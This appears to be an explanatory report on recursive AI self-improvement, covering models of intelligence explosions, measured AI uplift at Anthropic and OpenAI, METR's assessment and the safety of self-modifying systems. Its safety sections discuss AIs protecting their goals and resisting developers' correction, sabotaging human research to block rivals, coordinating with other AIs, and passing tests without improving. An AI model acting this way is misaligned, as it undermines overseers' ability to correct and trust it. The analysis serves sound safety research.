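Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far more thinking can replace more computation. Their model combines research compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*, into effective research effort, *F*. A parameter called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If *σ* is above 1, careful thought can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, extra thought soon becomes useless without them. For example, if *σ* = 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, then

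*F* = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*)

With *K* and *L* both at 1, *F* is also 1. A million times as many researchers would raise *F* to just under 2, and no number of researchers could raise it past 2.

When *σ* is above 1, an explosion in this model still requires *r* > 1. When *σ* is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

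Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that computation and labour replace each other easily. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed far more computation. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw computation, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

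The data cannot show which of these estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The higher estimate is also questionable, because if raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result.

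Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI systems doing research, with plenty of time, could also catch errors before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and work more on prompts and harnesses, which need little computation.

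These savings help less if experiments have to grow with the models to stay useful. A test on a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about a far more capable system. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to account for the fixed supply of chips. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

### Training takes time

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to wait for its next model to finish training, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. In the meantime, developers can improve an existing model with more post-training or a better harness, but nobody knows by how much.

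Developers could also use some of the gains in training efficiency to shorten training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer could use a thirtyfold gain to finish a run in a third of the time and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take eight months in total. At 90%, it would take 20 months. Gains used to shorten runs cannot also improve the model, so software progress accelerates less.

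Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date, as it does in the model at *r* = 2, only if the time taken by each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date. Suppose that a new model arrives every three months, and that four successive models improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Software is then 1,024 times better after a year, although no training run got any shorter.

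A minimum training time rules out infinite growth but not a dramatic acceleration. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not rule one out.

### Friction in complex projects

Even if AI surpasses people at many research tasks, it may not surpass them at the whole job. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to AI development, but expects friction to cancel part of each gain. According to Lambert, recursive self-improvement assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency. Lambert expects all three assumptions to break down as projects get more complex.

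One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single measurement, such as a model's error in predicting text, but lower error does not necessarily make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together across many measurements. Lambert estimates that the last 1 to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the challenge in post-training. Adding agents and computation also produces more repetition.

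Lambert still expects a year or more of rapid progress, but thinks the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In the growth model, software improves linearly when *r* = 0.5, with its level rising from 1 to 2 after 12 months, 4 after 36 months and 8 after 84 months. If "progress" means the level of software, Lambert's forecast implies that *r* is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. Friction alone does not show that *r* is that low, because a loop that loses half of every gain can still accelerate if the remaining half is large enough.

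Tasks that AI cannot do at all would be a bigger obstacle. Eth and Davidson consider a time when AI can do 95% of research tasks and human researchers concentrate on the remaining 5%. Those tasks would get 20 times as much human effort as before, a large speed-up that would happen only once because better software does not increase the number of people. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

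*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that includes other kinds of research and the wider economy. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The result depends heavily on the speed of automation, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

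### Limits on closed loops

Another objection concerns Good's step from one designer to a better one. If a model learns only from its own output, where does the new knowledge come from? *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) considers a model that generates its own training data, with no new human data, feedback from an environment or independent test. Let *X* be what the model is trying to learn about and *Zₜ* the model after *t* rounds. If each new model depends only on the previous one and on chance, then

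*I*(*Zₜ₊₁*; *X*) ≤ *I*(*Zₜ*; *X*)

where *I* is the amount of information that the model contains about *X*. It cannot increase, and in practice it usually falls because every round introduces errors. This can be hard to notice from inside the loop. In one case, a model that judged the outputs kept producing plausible criticisms while their quality collapsed.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that training to imitate a model can at best reproduce that model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that the gain from each round shrinks when each round changes the model less than the last. New data from outside can raise the gain again.

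These results do not apply to a system that gets corrections from outside. The corrections need not come from people. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. AI researchers can likewise train a model, measure how well it works and keep the changes that help. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement is stronger when the check is better. Formal verifiers are the strongest checks, and a model's unaided judgement of its own work is the weakest.

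Information limits therefore do little to prevent improvements in efficiency. A timer shows whether a program runs faster, and the old version provides answers to compare with the new version's answers. It is much harder to check whether a model has become better at choosing research problems.

An AI system can find improvements by testing them, as human engineers do, without proving everything about itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, therefore need not prevent self-improvement. Some critics argue that computability rules out an intelligence explosion, and they often cite this theorem. Yudkowsky refers readers to replies by Chalmers and others, and treats the size of the returns as the open question.

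### Gain, difficulty and delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* combines several of these objections in one model. Its "gain" is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Its "closure" is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, so friction of Lambert's kind would lower it. Its "difficulty" is how quickly further progress gets harder. Together they give a reproduction number:

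reproduction number = gain × closure ÷ difficulty

The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. In Chan and colleagues' equation, gain corresponds to *λ* and difficulty to *β*, so if nothing is lost along the way, the reproduction number is *λ*/*β*, which is *r*.

The model measures progress by the falling cost of performing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, which this report calls an efficiency gain. A system that made only efficiency gains could therefore cross the threshold if those gains made AI research cheaper.

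In the simplest version, a bigger budget or more staff speeds up research without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI development has become self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also go unnoticed, because a system that has just crossed the threshold may appear to progress normally.

The delay between an improvement and its use in research limits how fast amplification can happen. In Yudkowsky's uranium example, the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because about 0.6% of them emerged late. If all had emerged at once, the same *k* would have meant a doubling every tenth of a second. In the AI model, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect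 can at most double every six months, however much a company spends.

Amplification also ends as current methods approach their limits and difficulty rises, although a major new idea could restart it. The simulations below use a six-month delay and different levels of gain. They measure the time to AGI (artificial general intelligence) and the time from AGI to superintelligence. The model represents AGI and superintelligence as two points on its scale of progress.

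| Gain | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Higher gains shorten the second interval much more than the first because the effects compound. The rows are useful for comparison but are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain, the two points on the scale are arbitrary, and the 24 years in the first row comes from surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050.

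Improvements can also spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and what each learns from the other adds 0.4. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, so their progress amplifies itself, though it would not at either company alone. A limit that kept each company's own number below 1 might therefore fail to keep the number for the whole industry below 1.

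## How much AI contributes to AI research in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and an outside evaluator have measured how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes, how much faster it makes researchers, and how quickly new models improve. No company has published a direct test of whether its AI development is recursive. Code helps to complete tasks, completed tasks speed up research, and faster research produces better models, but a large gain at one step can produce only a small gain at the next.

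### Code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80%. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes files generated by ordinary software.

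Each engineer also adds more code. Lines added per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, which the company would hardly have devoted to those errors.

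Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how producing eight times as much code affects research output (Kwa, 2026). Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose that code has a weight of one third in research and everything else has a weight of two thirds:

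research = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If the amount of code then grows eightfold while other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^(1/3), which means it doubles. If half of the lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and research output has grown by about 60%.

### Tasks

Counting completed tasks avoids the problem of padding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

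The low score for inference code matters for any plan to let AI make models cheaper to run, because much of that work is writing such code. Claude's 52-fold speed-up came on a small program, and agents may be much less dependable on the large systems that serve users.

Doubling the success rate does not double the speed of research. Suppose a researcher can do a task in three hours, or spend half an hour handing it to an agent and checking the result, then do it from scratch without the agent if the agent fails. Using the agent takes an average of 2.8 hours of the researcher's time at a 23% success rate and 2.1 hours at 46%, so the researcher does such tasks about a third faster. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed between March and October.

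Anthropic's comparable figure is that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

In September Anthropic published a broader index that sorts its research and development work by how much of it AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the index's headline figure was 26%, the share of the work that Claude leads under human supervision. Benjamin Todd, a commentator, extrapolated the trend and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already does. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from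 several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these measurements.

The remaining work includes deciding what to try, and Anthropic has tested AI on this in two ways. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The most successful method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

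For the other test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step instead. A judge model that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This is real progress, but the sample consists of human mistakes. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

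### Research speed

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, they put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average.

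People are bad at this kind of estimate. METR (2026), which runs its own surveys, says their worst problem is that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence of low risk, and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic thinks the true speed-up in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

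Controlled trials give much lower numbers, but they have problems too. METR measured experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025 and found that they took 20% longer with AI tools. It began a larger trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the results probably left out the people who gained most. METR also could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It believes that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

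The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the speed-up in the second trial at 1.04 to 1.2 times. One of its forecasters considered this alongside Anthropic's survey and other evidence, and estimated that AI speeds up coding by a factor of about 2.

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up one person's work would not show how much it speeds up a whole project. If half of a project's time is staff work and half is waiting for training runs, making the staff 12 times faster makes the project only 1.8 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

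### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the end result, how fast the models improve. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

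Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that can be graded.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, and the result depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

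When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

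The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a conclusion depended on missing evidence. It wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check one of its most important findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over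 the next year.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

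### What the laboratories and the sceptics conclude

Anthropic interprets its figures on the basis that most AI progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and the company says Claude is now good at this. It expects its gains to compound because each person can direct far more work than before, even if people always have to choose the direction. It considers a stall unlikely because progress has not yet slowed on any capability it can measure. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish was more guarded after METR's assessment, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI emphasises that its agents perform unevenly and still describes people as central to AI development.

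Some outsiders make stronger claims than the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising, but a single doubling is not enough evidence for that.

A more sceptical view is that AI tools have made programmers more productive, as earlier software tools did, without changing the nature of research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a July 2025 workshop saw AI's role in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. When that speed-up began, chatbots could offer researchers little more than short pieces of code.

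Sceptics can also argue, from Anthropic's public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. METR's scores for unreleased models are evidence against this, because they keep rising faster than the old trend after the jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, and finds that a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The post also suggests that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones, in which case they add little independent evidence.

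A separate METR measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, also points to acceleration. It used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) says that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

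The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is part of the reason. The sceptics have a stronger case when they question the size of AI's contribution, because the best public estimate is a guess based partly on evidence that nobody outside Anthropic can see.

### Recursion in the strict sense

None of these figures shows that the improver itself is getting better. A company could automate most of its research with one model and use that model unchanged for ten years. Capabilities can also grow faster because of hiring or a new training method. Even if AI caused all of the speedup, a doubled pace would not show whether *r*, the returns to research, is above 1.

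METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from the end of November, is a small swap test, which compares an older and a newer improver from the same starting point. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of data). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

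Only the assistant differed, so hiring and extra chips cannot explain the result. The newer model made people better at improving a piece of training software. The pilot covered one well-defined task and tested only one step of the loop, because no one used the faster script to build Fable 5's successor. The gain was purely in efficiency, so the proposed limit on self-modification would still allow it.

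## Why self-modifying systems are hard to keep safe

In METR's pilot, people decided which changes to the script to keep. A system that modifies itself may make that decision itself, and the changes it keeps will shape its next decision. Four things can go wrong. The system's goals can change from one version to the next. There may be no way to verify a change before adopting it. The system can find ways to pass its tests without improving. And new versions can appear faster than people can review them. These problems need different remedies. For example, giving reviewers more time does not help if they rely on a bad test.

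### Why a system might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to keep its goals from changing. Suppose a system whose goal is to cure malaria considers an edit that would make it care about chess instead. It evaluates the edit by its current goal and rejects it because the edited system would cure fewer people. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, because future versions of a system are more likely to achieve a goal they still have.

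Omohundro uses the word "drives" for tendencies that AI systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is the drive to self-improve. He also expects systems to protect the way they measure success, though he discusses a few exceptional ones that would want to change their own goals.

If this is right, a self-modifying system would keep good goals through any number of changes, but it would also keep slightly wrong ones and have a reason to resist developers who tried to correct them. The argument also depends on the system being able to foresee how each change will affect its goals. That is doubtful for a neural network, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

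### How imperfect agents can deteriorate

In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim. They showed that an agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself if it always takes the best available action, foresees the consequences of modifying itself, and judges them by its current goals. No real system does all of this perfectly, so *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when an agent falls slightly short.

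In the model, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It values a reward that comes one step later only *γ* times as much, where *γ* is a number below 1. The total value of its rewards is therefore at most 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *γ*). At each step, the agent chooses an action and a policy, which is the rule it will use to choose at the next step. It modifies itself by choosing a new policy.

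Suppose the agent's choices at the start are worth at most *ε* less than the best ones. By step *t*, the future reward it is giving up can be as large as

min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

The proof relies on the agent discounting future losses. From its viewpoint at the start, a loss of *δ* at step *t* counts for only *γ*^(*t* − 1) × *δ*. The agent may accept the loss as long as this discounted amount is no more than *ε*. The actual loss can therefore be as large as *ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1), which grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

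With *γ* = 0.9, for instance, the maximum is 10, so an agent with *ε* = 0.1 starts within 1% of it. After 22 steps the agent can be losing a tenth of the maximum, and after 44 steps all of it. With *γ* = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, it can be losing everything after about 460 steps. An agent that cannot modify itself does not deteriorate like this, because it applies the same tolerance at every step. A self-modifying agent can switch to a policy that has no such limit, if the damage is far enough in the future that discounting brings it within the current tolerance.

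Imperfect knowledge is much less dangerous than imperfect optimisation. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too low a value of *γ*. These agents' losses do not grow over time. If an agent misjudges each reward by up to 0.01 and *γ* = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, whether or not it can modify itself. It always does what looks best according to its nearly correct knowledge, so it never adopts a policy that looks worse. If it also makes any optimisation errors, its losses can again grow exponentially.

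These are worst-case results, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody can step in to correct it.
- Modifying itself brings no reward or penalty and has no direct effect on the world.
- The agent runs forever and discounts the future exponentially.
- The agent is separate from its environment, although a real program is part of the world it acts on.
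- The size of each error has a fixed upper limit, and the model ignores how likely errors of different sizes are.

Tětek and colleagues point out that real agents need not do this badly. If the designers discount the future as the agent does, the loss never exceeds *ε* by their own standards. The problem arises when the designers care about the distant future but gave the agent a short horizon, perhaps because planning further ahead took too much computation. An agent that optimises almost perfectly may then not preserve its goals, even approximately.

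### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Omohundro's two drives can conflict. A system that protects its goals has a reason not to create a more capable version that might not share them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would hold back for this reason. (Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

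A system can learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded, so copying the original training goal into the successor would not solve the problem. Salib cites an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

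An AI trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would be better by the original reward, but by the first AI's own standards it would be a failure and a competitor for metal. The same thing could happen if the first AI retrained itself instead of building a second system. Salib regards running on faster hardware as comparatively low-risk, though a large increase in speed might still alter a system's priorities.

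Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities. It has to be able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of a successor with different goals, and to align a successor, which here means making it share the AI's own goals. Salib rates the danger to people for each order:

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
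| Recognise danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, recognise danger, align | Improves, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise danger | Improves without a pause | High |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the order in the first row by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI also has to understand goals to improve itself deliberately, and that understanding is nearly enough to recognise the danger. If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, people would probably solve it soon too, so the last row is less alarming than it looks.

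From this, Salib predicted that progress would level off at roughly human-level AI, "at least if AIs have their way". The abilities seem to be arriving in the order he expected. GPT-4 could explain the danger but was poor at machine-learning research. Newer models are much better at that research, and alignment remains unsolved. But METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up instead of levelling off. Salib's argument offers little protection while AI systems comply with people's requests to help build their successors.

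A cautious AI could also begin with changes that seem unlikely to affect its goals, such as better tools, and use the gains to attempt riskier ones. And an AI that held back might fall behind others. Salib thinks AI systems could avoid such a race more easily than people can, for example by showing each other their code. AI systems might also sabotage human research to prevent more capable rivals, which would slow AI progress.

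### Proof before every change

One way to avoid bad changes is to require a proof that each change is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that works this way. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which assigns a value to future rewards and accounts for the resources that computation uses.

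The proof searcher looks for a possible rewrite and a proof that making that rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine left its code alone, it could keep searching and perhaps find a better rewrite. A valid proof therefore also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's limited resources.

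If this design's axioms describe the world wrongly, or if its utility function omits something people care about, the machine could produce a valid proof that a harmful change is beneficial.

The machine must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's theorem implies that some improvements may have no such proof, and for others the proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people regularly adopt changes without proof, after trying them out.

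No one can produce proofs of this kind for current AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it sounds like an obvious improvement. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and no one has axioms that describe that training.

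### Why no automatic check can be perfect

A less demanding approach is to let an automatic procedure of any kind decide which modifications to approve, whether or not it uses proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) that no such procedure can approve all genuine improvements and nothing else.

In one formal model, an agent is a program. A certifier, *V*, receives the current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and must always finish and answer "approve" or "reject". In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The replacement *q* is an improvement if it scores higher than *p*.

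Suppose a perfect certifier existed. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now write *q* as follows:

1. Run the certifier on *p* and *q*.
2. If it approves *q*, output 0.
3. If it rejects *q*, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If the certifier approves *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the certifier rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement. The certifier is wrong in both cases, so a perfect certifier cannot exist.

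The proof works for many other scores that meet two conditions. At least one possible score must be better than another, and the score must depend only on what a program computes, not how. Two programs that give the same output for every input must therefore get the same score, even if one is a thousand times faster. The theorem does not cover scores for running time or memory use, so it leaves open whether a certifier could reliably approve savings in computation, which is relevant to the case for limiting self-modification to efficiency.

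The theorem also does not rule out a certifier that avoids only one kind of mistake. It can avoid approving bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by approving everything. A Gödel machine is a more useful example of a certifier that avoids approving bad changes. It approves only improvements if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any certifier of this type misses infinitely many improvements.

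Several workarounds fail. A certifier that uses random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time on each decision cannot exist either. Keeping the certifier's code secret makes the bad case harder to find, but does not remove it. Asking the certifier to pick one improvement from a list, instead of judging each proposal, also fails because the program that writes the list can defeat the certifier in the same way.

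The theorem applies only to fully automatic checks, so it does not show how reliable human reviewers are. It is also a worst-case result. A certifier could work well on every change a real system proposes, even though it would fail on some strange program.

Moser and colleagues also show how to restore a guarantee. If the certifier checks a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, it can reliably find one that scores higher within that time. The self-referring program no longer breaks the guarantee, because it can't run the whole certifier within the time limit.

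But the certifier now measures something slightly different from what people wanted. For example, an agent might be able to solve all ten problems on a test but finish each one just after the time limit, so it scores 0. An update then makes it solve one problem quickly and fail another completely. Its score rises to 1, so the certifier is right by its own measure to approve the update, even though the agent can now solve only nine problems. After five such updates, the agent scores 5 and can solve only five problems.

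In this example, the agent got faster at some tasks and lost the ability to do others, and the test's time limit hid the loss. This happened without anyone cheating or any program referring to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit.

### Tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. It uses that agent's test records to propose a new feature, which the agent then adds to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

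The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of tasks that require changes to existing Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on, up from 20% for the first agent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen, so all of the gain came from the code around it. Later agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and try a task several times and choose the best attempt.

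To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, and that version's gains soon tapered off. The improvements made with self-modification also carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

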